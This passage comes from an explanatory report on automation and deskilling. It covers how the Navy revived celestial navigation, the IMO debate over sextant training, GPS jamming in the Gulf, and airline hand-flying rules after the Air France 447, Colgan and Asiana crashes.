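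The aircraft carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower is a better guide to more ordinary skill. Its quartermasters were practising every day in 2020 (Lowe, 2020, *Written in the Stars*). Quartermaster 3rd Class Daisy Nunezlopez's first fix was 40 miles out, and with practice she got within 10 miles. That is good enough to aim for the right part of a coast, but well short of what the Essex team managed. She was learning from Senior Chief Michael Ferrara, who had started in 1999, before the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation to the fleet, and who kept a journal of a couple of decades of fixes.

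A willing captain mattered as much as a good teacher. Stanton thought most commanding officers would have called the Essex plan too risky, since the captain would take the blame if the navigator failed. Essex's captain, Kelly Fletcher, approved it with a detailed safety plan. Porter's crossing also began with people aboard who wanted to do it, so these voyages are weak evidence about ships without an enthusiast.

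### The daily rule that crews skipped

Since 2015 the Navy's manual for navigation departments has required each ship to complete a celestial "Day's Work in Navigation" daily, so every crew should already have been practising. Benfold's crew did a full version on the way to Guam. They fixed the ship's position from the stars at dawn and dusk, took sun sights in the morning, and found their latitude from the sun's height at noon. They also checked the gyrocompass against the direction of the sun, moon and planets.

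O'Donnell has asked more than 1,000 students on the Newport course, all training to be navigators or assistant navigators, whether they had done a day's work of this kind. Fewer than half said they had. This is an instructor's informal tally, and some students may have served on ships where somebody else did the work. But the tally includes anyone who had done it even once, so the share of ships completing the routine every day was probably far lower than the share of students who had tried it.

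Most of the students admitted that celestial navigation was the first part of the job they sacrificed to keep up with administrative duties. A navigator may also be a department head and the senior watch officer, and has to prepare the ship for inspections. Somebody will notice a bad inspection, but skipping a star sight has no consequence while GPS is working, and the sight would give a less accurate position than GPS anyway. Patriot's captain, Lt. Cmdr. Jonathan Volkle, similarly told Fairbanks in 2020 that celestial navigation was briefly taught to junior quartermasters and navigators and "rarely practiced at sea".

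Another weakness of the rule was that the people supposed to follow it were also best placed to neglect it. O'Donnell and Chlaupek want navigators to hand in the previous day's checklist with the noon reports, so that the captain would see when it was missing. They also want captains to take navigators off the watch rota whenever possible, to give them time to practise and teach. That would leave the ship with one fewer watch officer, which may be why captains need to be urged to do it.

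### A longer course and a new order

By July 2026 the Navy had issued a new order on practice at sea. It had also lengthened the Newport course from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. Students take noon sights of the sun from the school's roof and learn the constellations at a planetarium. Only part of the course is about celestial navigation, because it also covers the Voyage Management System.

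Lt. Anthony Kennedy, one of the instructors, credits the longer course with a 17 percent rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted students. The rise is encouraging, but it only reflects what students can do in Newport. Graduates who then stopped using a sextant would probably lose much of their accuracy within months.

The new order is meant to prevent this. The commander of the Navy's surface forces has directed that all ships making open-ocean transits "shall practice celestial navigation during those periods". The Department of War quotes only that part of the order and doesn't give its date or the number of ships that have complied. An older U.S. Navy policy required ships to stay proficient in some alternative to their main system, but said only that finding a position by celestial means "should not be precluded".

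The order covers fewer days than the daily rule of 2015, but it could still produce more practice. An ocean crossing gives a crew several days with an open horizon and no coast to worry about, and a captain can easily check at the end whether anyone used the sextant. However, "practice" could mean a single noon sight or a whole crossing like Essex's. O'Donnell and Chlaupek had asked for the whole crossing, on every extended transit.

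So far the evidence that crews are practising consists of individual cases, which don't show how many ships don't practise. Gasdia (2024), in *USS Bataan Quartermaster Takes Celestial Readings*, photographed a sailor in the Atlantic entering sights into STELLA in March 2024. O'Donnell says Newport's graduates "brag about what they did at sea, navigating 3,000 miles with no GPS".

The U.S. Navy has also changed what it expects of quartermasters. The opening job description in its 2025 occupational standard did not mention celestial navigation. *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Quartermaster (QM)* (2026) describes them as assisting with all methods of navigation, "including celestial means". Its core tasks for junior petty officers include fixing the ship's position from the stars and spotting signs of jamming, which drowns out satellite signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with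 false ones. More senior quartermasters must be able to supervise a day's celestial work without GPS.

O'Donnell makes an argument for this training that would hold even if GPS never failed. He says that students who begin with analog methods come to understand what the electronic systems are doing. When they later look at a ship's Voyage Management System, they can say "that doesn't look right" and search for the fault instead of trusting the screen. Bainbridge made a similar point about control-room operators. O'Donnell relies on his teaching experience and on what he hears from the fleet, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a comparison of crews with and without the training.

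How much a sextant helps with this depends on the size of the error. A navigator whose sights are accurate to 2 miles should notice if GPS puts the ship 10 miles from its true position, but would have no reason to question a position that is half a mile off, even though that can be enough to put a ship on a reef. Newport also teaches students to combine radar fixes with paper charts, and near land that habit would probably catch more errors than star sights.

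## Merchant shipping: GPS jamming and the debate over keeping the sextant

Merchant officers kept learning celestial navigation while the Navy dropped it and brought it back. The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), a 1978 treaty that sets minimum training for merchant crews worldwide, still requires deck officers to learn it. Merchant ships face the same jamming and spoofing as warships, and they cannot use encrypted military signals. But while the Navy was moving towards ordering its ships to practise celestial navigation at sea, the governments that write the merchant rules were discussing how much of it merchant officers still needed to learn.

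### A subject that takes up room

In December 2007, Norway asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for the treaty, to remove celestial navigation from officers' required skills. Norway wanted to make room for training in integrated navigation systems and in managing the bridge team. It also pointed out that international safety rules did not require ships to carry a sextant, so officers could qualify with an instrument that their ships might not carry. Governments made major changes to the treaty in 2010 but kept celestial navigation in it.

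The same competition for training time has returned in the current review of the treaty. Delegates spent its first phase listing places where the rules were outdated, unclear or missing something. IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) numbers these "gaps", of which there are 416. The entries on navigation point in different directions:

| Gap number | What the entry calls for |
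|---|---|
| 125 and 140 | Review celestial navigation along with other subjects, such as weather |
| 126 and 141 | Adjust the training, taking compass errors into account |
| 127 | Review celestial navigation together with Loran and Decca, two older radio systems |
| 128 | Update skills to reflect new technology, including celestial navigation software |
| 129 | Delete celestial navigation, the sextant and compass checks by the sun and stars |
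| 143 | Make senior officers aware of spoofing and jamming |

The sub-committee in charge of the review agreed to this list as a starting point, without committing anyone to a particular solution. The list does not identify who called for outright deletion, because the document number next to that proposal is incomplete.

The "adjust" entries match the wording of a draft in the European Commission's *Union submission to the International Maritime Organization's 1st Intersessional Working Group* (2024), written on behalf of all 27 EU states. The Commission accepted much of Norway's old argument. Celestial navigation takes up a lot of course time for something officers rarely use, and modern receivers can combine three or more satellite systems. But those systems operate in a narrow band of frequencies, so they are easy to disrupt locally, and their operators might switch them off in a global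 conflict. The Commission concluded that finding a position from the stars "is still necessary but could be limited and adjusted".

It also warned against cutting the subject without looking at compasses. Officers on watch must determine the error of the ship's standard compass, and comparing it with a second compass does not meet that duty. At sunrise or sunset they can check it against the sun, without a sextant:

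sin A = sin Dec ÷ cos L

L is the ship's latitude, Dec is the sun's declination, and A is how far north or south of due east the sun rises. At 25° N, with the sun's declination at 10° N:

sin A = 0.1736 ÷ 0.9063 ≈ 0.1916

A ≈ 11°

The sun therefore rises 11 degrees north of due east, on a bearing of 079°. If the compass shows 081°, it reads two degrees too high. This calculation is useful even when GPS is working, so officers can keep in practice with it more easily than with a star fix.

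India has submitted draft amendments on entries 125 and 140. According to INTERCARGO's *Pre-Brief for the twelfth session of the IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element* (2026), a guide for owners of dry cargo ships, India wants to add skills for new rules and technology and remove outdated requirements. Both entries also cover subjects other than celestial navigation, so the amendments are not clear evidence that India wants to drop the sextant.

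### What Britain's working group would keep

A British review of trainee officers' education suggests what "limited and adjusted" might mean in a classroom. In *Deck* (2023), the Cadet Training & Modernisation Working Group reviewed all 27 detailed items in the celestial navigation syllabus and would keep two unchanged, using the sextant and taking observations with it. The group called such observations a secondary means of checking a ship's position on ocean voyages.

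The group recommended removing two items on time zones because the syllabus covered them elsewhere. It also proposed no longer teaching the parts of a sextant or how to maintain a chronometer, the ship's precision clock, since modern chronometers do not need maintenance. For 21 of the remaining items, from using the almanac to plotting a fix, it recommended teaching with software first and keeping manual calculation as a backup. It rated checking the compass by the sun and stars as essential, but wanted software to do most of that arithmetic too.

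This is close to what the US Naval Academy said it was doing in 1998, when it kept some sextant work and gave the calculations to a computer. That division makes sense if only GPS fails, because the software can run without a satellite signal. A ship that also lost its computers would need someone who could work a sight by hand, which was the skill in shortest supply on Essex. The working group also suggested requiring cadets to practise at sea what they had learned ashore. Otherwise, they could pass the course and then forget it, like the Navy navigators who skipped their daily star sights.

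### The question in February 2026

Governments discussed the sextant again at an IMO session that ended on 27 February 2026. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*, a summary by a company that certifies ships, lists "How much celestial navigation training is still needed today?" among the continuing discussions. Governments also had many other subjects to consider. INTERCARGO counted 168 papers on the treaty review alone, including proposals for training in cybersecurity, mental health and ballast water handling.

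Adding those subjects without cutting others would make courses longer. According to IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee*, the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, warned delegates not to underestimate the combined effect of new requirements on seafarers. Celestial navigation is an obvious candidate for cuts, as it was in the US Navy when young officers needed time to learn electronic charts.

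A working group continued the discussions from 2 to 6 March. The provisional outcomes listed in *IMO STCW Review* (2026), published by the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, include no decision on celestial navigation. The main result was an intention to let shore-based simulators replace up to three months of the sea service that new officers must complete. Depending on the details, that could leave trainees with less time to take sights from a moving deck.

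The existing requirement therefore stays in force for now. The Nautical Institute expects governments to consider the whole package in summer 2030 and adopt it late that year. David Appleton, who represented the seafarers' union Nautilus at the meetings, told Robinson (2026), in *Tales from the international training review*, that "nothing is agreed until everything's agreed", so even the provisional outcomes could still change.

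### When ships in the Gulf lost GPS

A crisis began in the Gulf the day after the February session ended, and GPS interference affected roughly 1,100 ships in and around the Gulf after 28 February. Interference had also disrupted the signals of close to a thousand ships a day in the region during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

Those totals measure exposure more than danger. A ship whose position jumped for a few minutes may count the same as one that went without GPS for days, and neither necessarily came close to an accident. The totals also don't show how quickly each crew noticed the problem.

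Officers can find it hard to notice when satellite positioning fails. INTERTANKO's *Proposed addition of navigational competence to navigate safely in a Global Navigation* (2023), a submission by an association of tanker owners, explains that an electronic chart may accept a false position without raising an alarm. During navigation audits at sea, INTERTANKO's members sometimes saw even experienced, well-trained officers miss a failed satellite input or respond too slowly. These members' reports do not include a count, but they suggest that a fallback skill is of little use to an officer who does not realise it is needed.

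False positions can also mislead other ships. Most large vessels broadcast their position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which gets the position from satellite navigation. INTERTANKO cites the 2018 collision between the tanker Sanchi and the cargo ship CF Crystal, whose officers had relied on AIS alone to avoid other vessels. Hong Kong's investigators found that the course nearby ships would have received from CF Crystal differed by 20 to 25 degrees from the course on its own recorder. Jamming did not cause the collision, but it makes such overreliance on one source more dangerous.

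In the Gulf, crews fell back on radar, visual bearings and matching the shoreline, none of which needs a satellite. Radar measures the distance to a headland, which puts the ship somewhere on a circle around it. The distance to a second landmark gives another circle, and the ship is at one of the points where the two cross. A visual bearing puts the ship on a straight line from a lighthouse or other charted object, and two such lines cross at its position. To match the shoreline, an officer lays the radar picture over the electronic chart. If the two coastlines appear half a mile apart, the position feeding the chart is probably wrong by about that much.

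Officers can also keep to a planned track without calculating a position. In parallel indexing, they draw a line on the radar screen to mark how far from a fixed object the ship should pass. The ship is on track as long as the object's echo moves along the line, and too close or too far away if the echo drifts off it. INTERTANKO also wants officers to compare the depth under the ship with the depth on the chart.

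A sextant is a poor substitute for these methods in a crowded strait. The shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz are two miles wide, which is about the average error of Essex's well-prepared team in the open Pacific. An officer could not tell from a fix that good whether the ship was in the correct lane. At 12 knots a ship covers two miles in ten minutes, and the next chance of a star fix may be half a day away. A sextant also gives no information about nearby ships.

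Unlike ocean fixes, the compass check is useful close to land. If a compass is two degrees out, a bearing on a lighthouse five miles away will place the line about 320 metres to one side of the ship. An officer who has checked the compass against the sun that morning can correct for this. Deleting everything under gap 129 would therefore remove a small but useful piece of celestial navigation along with the ocean fixes.

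### Backing up satellites with other equipment

Shipowners could instead buy an electronic backup. The simplest option is a receiver that uses several satellite systems, such as America's GPS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou. If one system breaks down or its operator switches it off, the receiver can still use the others, and a mismatch between their readings can reveal a fault. But a jammer that covers the part of the radio spectrum they share can block them all.

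Nobody can jam an inertial system, which starts from a known position, measures every acceleration and turn, and works out how far the ship has moved. Small measurement errors build up, however. If the system reads acceleration wrong by 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the pull of gravity, then after ten minutes:

position error = ½ × 0.001 × 600² = 180 metres

More expensive inertial systems have smaller errors, but all of them eventually need a position fix from another source. They therefore work well during brief jamming but less well on a crossing that takes days.

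Ground-based radio can provide that fix. eLoran, a modern version of the Loran system, uses transmitters on land that send precisely timed, low-frequency pulses. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a receiver can convert arrival times into distances. It needs at least three stations, because it must work out its own clock error as well as its position. The signals are much stronger than those from satellites by the time they reach a ship, so they are much harder to jam. However, governments have to build and run the stations, and ships beyond their range get no benefit. Gap 127 groups celestial navigation with Loran as a method in need of updating, which is a little odd because Loran's successor is now a candidate to back up GPS.

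A related system called R-Mode adds timing signals to coastal radio stations that already serve ships. In June 2026 an IMO sub-committee completed draft standards for R-Mode receivers and submitted them for approval in December, according to DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)*. The standards set out what a receiver must be able to do, but they do not by themselves require shipowners to buy one or governments to provide the signals.

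### Did the crisis create demand for training?

The clearest request for manual training came in November 2023, more than two years before the crisis. INTERTANKO proposed that every officer in charge of a watch should have to show, both in a simulator and on a training ship, that they could navigate without reliable satellite positions. They would have to recognise the failure, know which equipment it affected and plot the ship's position by other means. The proposal lists radar, visual bearings, depth and dead reckoning but does not mention the sextant, even though INTERTANKO was worried about the same threat that had persuaded many people in the Navy to bring it back.

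There is little sign of new demand after the crisis began. The working group met in the first week and provisionally agreed on general cybersecurity training, but the published outcomes include nothing specific on losing GPS. In May, Robinson reported that Nautilus members most wanted to hear about new fuels, simulators, sexual harassment and a qualification for electrical officers.

The timetable partly explains this. Governments had to submit their proposals by 21 November 2025 and any comments on them by 2 January 2026, so none of the papers could have responded to the events of 28 February. The next full session is in spring 2027. A government that wants more training because of the Gulf may not have had a chance to propose it yet, and shipping companies can drill their crews without waiting for the IMO.

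The case that the crisis led to spending on equipment is not much stronger, because a technical standard completed about three months after the interference began was almost certainly in preparation beforehand. But equipment is further along than training. Governments were due to vote on a backup receiver within the year, while they may not settle how much celestial navigation an officer needs until 2030.

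## Hand flying: from fatal accidents to airline training rules

Airlines had fatal accidents to learn from, whereas the Navy and the shipping industry argued about the sextant without a wreck that one would have prevented. Between February 2009 and July 2013, three airliners crashed after becoming dangerously slow. In each case, investigators criticised how the pilots handled and monitored the aircraft. Regulators responded with new training rules. These rules don't require airline pilots to fly by hand regularly on ordinary flights, although it is commonly believed that they do.

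### Three systems and several degrees of hand flying

An airliner's autopilot moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft on a chosen heading, altitude or route. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed. The flight director only gives guidance. It shows crossbars on the pilot's main display, and a pilot who keeps the aircraft lined up with them follows the path the computer has worked out.

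Pilots can switch these systems off separately, so hand flying comes in degrees. A pilott who disconnects only the autopilot steers by hand, but a computer still sets the path and holds the speed. Flying on "raw data", without the crossbars, means working out from the basic instruments where the aircraft is going and how to respond. This is harder and exercises the cognitive part of the skill, which people tend to lose faster than the physical part.

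Automation can control a modern airliner from just after take-off until landing. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that pilots use it 90 percent of the time but said no industry-wide analysis supported this figure, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016). One of the two pilots, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft by hand or through the autopilot. The other, called the pilot monitoring, checks the instruments and the first pilot's actions.

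### Air France 447: from blocked sensors to a stall

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. Search teams recovered its flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed 23 months later, and the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight.

The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. Shortly after 2:10 in the morning, ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed by sensing the pressure of the oncoming air.

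At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Because the speed readings no longer agreed, the flight control computers switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which does not stop a pilot from raising the nose too far. The less experienced copilot, in the right-hand seat, took the controls. He moved the stick almost from stop to stop to control the roll and pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11 in ten seconds.

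The aircraft climbed and slowed. The other copilot called out that they had lost the speed readings, and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little. By 2:10:49 the nose was about 6 degrees up and the left-hand speed display was working again.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. The air then no longer flows smoothly over the wing, which loses much of its lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. At 2:10:49 the angle was just under 5 degrees, so the aircraft had not stalled. Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected maximum thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, and then began to fall.

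The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds, the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped because the system discards angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The aircraft was still dropping through about 35,000 feet at some 10,000 feet a minute. About half a minute later, the pilot flying lowered the nose. The readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to set off the alarm.

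The recording ended at 2:14:28. The last values show how far the aircraft was from normal flight. It was moving forward at 107 knots, or about 10,836 feet a minute, and falling at 10,912 feet a minute:

angle of descent = arctan(10,912 ÷ 10,836) ≈ 45°

The nose was still pointing 16 degrees above the horizon. In still air, the wing would have met the oncoming air at an angle of about 61 degrees, compared with about 2.5 degrees in level cruise. The original fault, ice falsifying the speed displays, had lasted at most 61 seconds.

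The BEA attributed the accident partly to poor manual flying. The pilot flying made inputs that destabilised a stable aircraft, and neither copilot had any training in hand flying at high altitude. Poor monitoring also contributed, because the other copilot noticed the climb late and did not get it fully corrected. The crew never connected the missing speeds with the procedure for that failure and never recognised the stall. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the speeds disagreed. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back several times, which may have led the pilots to think their inputs were right.

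The pilot flying had practised a loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator only four months earlier, so lack of recent practice is not a full explanation. The BEA observed that such exercises were repetitive and well known to crews, which made them poor preparation for a surprise. The copilots had never learned to hand fly at high altitude, which is closer to never-skilling than to skill decay.

### Colgan 3407 and Asiana 214

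On 12 February 2009, three and a half months before the Air France accident, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The pilots had chatted about personal matters throughout the flight. According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, the first officer chose an approach speed for ice-free conditions while the stall warning was set for ice, so the warning would go off 13 knots above the crew's target speed.

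The aircraft slowed on the approach, and neither pilot reacted to the signs on their displays. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, then startled the captain into pulling back, and this stalled the wing. When another device, the stick pusher, pushed the column forward to lower the nose, the captain pulled against it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Loss of Control on Approach, Colgan Air, Inc*, gives the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause.

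The NTSB attributed the pilots' failure to notice the falling speed to a "significant breakdown" in monitoring. It also found that the captain had never built a good foundation in instrument flying and that the airline had not addressed this weakness. Fatigue probably impaired both pilots. None of this suggests that automation had eroded a skill the captain once had, so the crash is weak evidence of deskilling, though it is a good argument for better basic training.

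Asiana flight 214 is a better example of automation dependence. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed.

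At 500 feet the aircraft was briefly at the right speed, but its engines were still idling and it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. They tried to do so only below 100 feet, and the aircraft hit a seawall. Three passengers died.

The NTSB's probable cause includes all three kinds of failure: the pilots managed the descent badly, unintentionally turned off the automatic speed control, and did not monitor their speed. The NTSB also blamed Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for explaining the automation poorly. The slides in its *Operational Factors* describe the pilot flying as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. At a normal descent rate of 700 feet a minute, they would fly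 by hand for less than a minute and a half on each approach.

In a letter to Asiana's chief executive, the NTSB (2014) asked the airline to allow more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Outside a simulator, the pilot had never attempted a visual approach in a 777 without vertical guidance from the runway's landing system before the accident flight. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its training syllabus, which met part of the request.

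The accidents support different remedies. More hand flying on ordinary approaches might well have helped the Asiana pilot, but it would have done little for the Air France copilots, who needed to practise hand flying at an altitude where airliners have to use the autopilot.

### What regulators required and what they encouraged

Concern about automation was older than these crashes. The FAA had published a report on how crews and automated cockpits work together in 1996. Congress acted after the Colgan crash, with a 2010 airline safety law that told the FAA to require training in recognising and recovering from stalls and upsets. (An upset is an unsafe attitude or speed that can lead to loss of control.)

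The FAA's first step on hand flying itself was a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), issued on 4 January, six months before the Asiana crash. The FAA cited an analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents that had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights, when the workload was low and the airspace allowed it.

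The binding rule came in November 2013. It requires US airlines to train pilots in six areas of manual flying:

- preventing and recovering from upsets
- flying a departure and an arrival by hand
- slow flight, just above the speed at which the stall warning sounds
- coping with a loss of reliable airspeed
- recovering from a stall or from activation of the stick pusher
- recovering from a bounced landing

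The list includes the failures in both the Air France and Colgan accidents. *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System* (Scovel, 2019) gives the airlines' compliance deadline as 12 March 2019, ten years and a month after the Colgan crash. Pilots perform these manoeuvres in simulators, so an airline can satisfy this part of the rule without anyone switching off an autopilot on a passenger flight.

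The FAA advised airlines on hand flying during ordinary flights but did not require it. Its second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (May 2017), went further than the first by recommending that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight. The captain should decide case by case, considering factors such as weather, traffic and tiredness. In 2022 the FAA gathered its advice into a longer document, the advisory circular *Flightpath Management*. Niles, in *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*, pointed out that the draft was not prescriptive, and the circular describes its contents as "guidance and recommended practices".

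The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave similar advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, a bulletin published in April 2013 that cited the FAA's first alert. Every page stated that the recommendations were not mandatory. EASA had found that some European airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA asked airlines to write the conditions for hand flying into their manuals and agree them with their national regulator.

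| Document | Binding? | In training | On ordinary flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA alert, January 2013 | No | Emphasise hand flying | Give pilots suitable opportunities |
| EASA bulletin, April 2013 | No | Emphasise hand flying | Practise when feasible |
| FAA training rule, November 2013 | Yes, from March 2019 | Six areas of manual flying | No set amount of hand flying |
| FAA alert, May 2017 | No | Treat hand flying as the foundation of other skills | Permit and encourage it |
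| FAA circular, November 2022 | No | Recommended practices | Give pilots suitable opportunities |

The 2017 alert also advised airlines against quotas for hand flying "unless based on scientific evidence", and gave ten hours a month as an example of what to avoid. The FAA did not explain why. One likely reason is that a pilot behind on a quota might catch up by flying by hand in bad weather or when tired. Without a quota, however, nobody can easily tell whether a pilot has practised enough.

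Some airlines may set a minimum amount of hand flying. For its 2020 survey, *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills*, the airlines' trade association IATA asked pilots to describe their employers' policies. One pilot replied that they fly raw-data approaches "at least once per month". IATA does not name the airline, and the pilot may have been describing a personal habit.

After the Colgan crash, the NTSB had already found that safety alerts were ineffective because the FAA did not have to check or record how airlines responded. It recommended a system for doing so. The FAA still issued its 2013 and 2017 advice on hand flying as alerts.

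### Did pilots fly by hand more often?

The Inspector General's audit is the best check on the first alert. Between March 2014 and November 2015, auditors visited nine airlines they had picked at random from 81. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This policy resembled the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

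Nine airlines are too few to estimate how common such policies were, because two out of nine is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3 to 60 percent. It is more revealing that only two of the airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The other seven could not have known whether the alert had changed anything, and the FAA had not tried to find out.

The auditors also found that none of the nine airlines' initial simulator training programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand, and that one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who tested others on the FAA's behalf said that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. The 2013 rule should have made this harder once it took effect, because examiners now have to see pilots fly an arrival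 and a departure by hand. Lowy (2016), in *Government not ensuring airline pilots’ skills are sharp*, reported that the FAA agreed to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough practice. The auditors were not satisfied with the FAA's reply, which cited the new rule without showing that the training in it would be enough.

IATA's survey is much larger, with 5,650 pilots, but it provides little evidence about the United States. Only 4 percent of those who gave a location were based in North America, compared with 30 percent in Europe and 26 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. Pilots also chose whether to respond, and many skipped questions.

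The pilots' answers suggest that airlines differ greatly in how much hand flying they allow. About 57 percent of European pilots said their airline allowed and supported hand flying without any limitations, compared with 13 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. In a separate question, 58 percent of all respondents said their airline encouraged hand flying when conditions were suitable, but 31 percent said their airline wanted the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible before landing.

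In an IATA survey, 53 percent of pilots said they never flew the most demanding kind of manual approach, with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, and 44 percent said they never turned off the autopilot and autothrottle together. When asked on what share of approaches they turned off the autopilot alone, pilots gave answers ranging from none (19 percent) to all (16 percent), probably because some counted the last few hundred feet before landing and others did not.

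Recorded flight data are more reliable than pilots' recollections. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. Five minutes is about 4 percent of a two-hour flight, well below the 10 percent implied by the FAA officials' estimate.

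Long-haul pilots get even less practice, because they take off and land so rarely. In the six months before the Air France accident, the copilot at the controls spent 368 hours in the air but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. At five minutes of hand flying for each pair, that would come to about an hour and a half.

The survey and the flight data show that pilots were still doing little hand flying 7 and 11 years after the first alert. Neither can be compared with figures from before 2013, so they can't show whether the alerts had any effect.

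### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

Pilots seem to agree that hand flying matters. In IATA's survey, about four in five disagreed that practising it was becoming less important. Yet 37 percent had at some point been reluctant to disconnect the autopilot. They cited tiredness, bad weather, busy airspace and lack of confidence, but also what their employer might do to them.

Airlines record data from every flight and flag deviations from set limits, such as flying too fast on approach. One pilot told IATA that colleagues want to avoid an email or phone call from the safety department, so they decide it is "better to stay out of trouble and under the radar". Others described warning letters and dismissals. One said the airline's manuals appeared to encourage hand flying while its safety culture discouraged it. IATA did not count how many airlines punish pilots in this way, but it heard of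 the practice often enough to recommend that airlines monitor hand flying "in a non-punitive way".

The pilots who most need practice have the most reason to avoid it, because they are the most likely to exceed a limit. But investigators and regulators had good reasons for wanting the data. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB recommended compulsory flight data monitoring but insisted that airlines use it for safety, not punishment. EASA wanted airlines to use it to weigh the benefits of hand flying against the loss of precision. As a compromise, RASG-PA suggests that airlines tolerate larger deviations by crews who are practising until their flying improves.

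Company policies against hand flying have some basis in safety. EASA and the FAA both say that automation has made flying safer, in the same documents that call for more practice. Hand flying also takes up attention. In IATA's survey, 82 percent of pilots said that it affected how the crew worked together, and many explained that it gave the pilot monitoring more to do and less time for checking. Poor monitoring contributed to all three accidents, so an airline has to weigh a small extra risk on today's flight against a pilot's ability to cope with a failure years from now. The FAA's advice to practise in good weather and light traffic keeps the immediate risk low, but it also rules out many flights at busy airports.

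Airspace rules also reduce pilots' chances to fly by hand. Above 29,000 feet, air traffic controllers now keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. This fits more aircraft into the most fuel-efficient altitudes, but airlines must use the autopilot there to hold height precisely. Nearer the ground, satellite-guided procedures let aircraft follow narrow paths into crowded airports. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 of these procedures by the time of the 2016 audit, and the auditors expected chances to fly by hand to keep shrinking as it added more.

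Simulators are therefore the only place where most airline pilots can practise what the Air France crew needed to do. Airbus has given hand flying a bigger part in simulator training. In 2014 it announced that pilots learning to fly the new A350 would spend their first session flying by hand, before being introduced to the automation. But in IATA's survey, published 11 years after the accident, only 18 percent of respondents said their manual training covered cruise, the lowest figure for any phase of flight. Almost a third felt less competent at handling aircraft at high speed and high altitude.

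Pilots also get little time to hand fly in the simulator. About 60 percent said that hand flying took up less than a fifth of their recurrent training, and those who gave a figure typically put it at about 30 minutes a session. One explained that there were "too many items to be covered". On whether simulator training could make up for a lack of hand flying on ordinary flights, 1,632 pilots disagreed and 1,161 agreed.

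## How fast pilots lose and regain manual flying skill

In the main experiments on airline pilots, researchers put working pilots in simulators, took the automation away and graded what they could still do. The results suggest that pilots who seldom fly by hand can still steer an airliner, though less precisely than those who practise. They have more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft is and working out what has failed. The experiments did not follow pilots for months while their hand flying faded, or time how quickly it came back.

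### Steering lasts longer than navigating

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines whether automation has the same effect on pilots who fly regularly.

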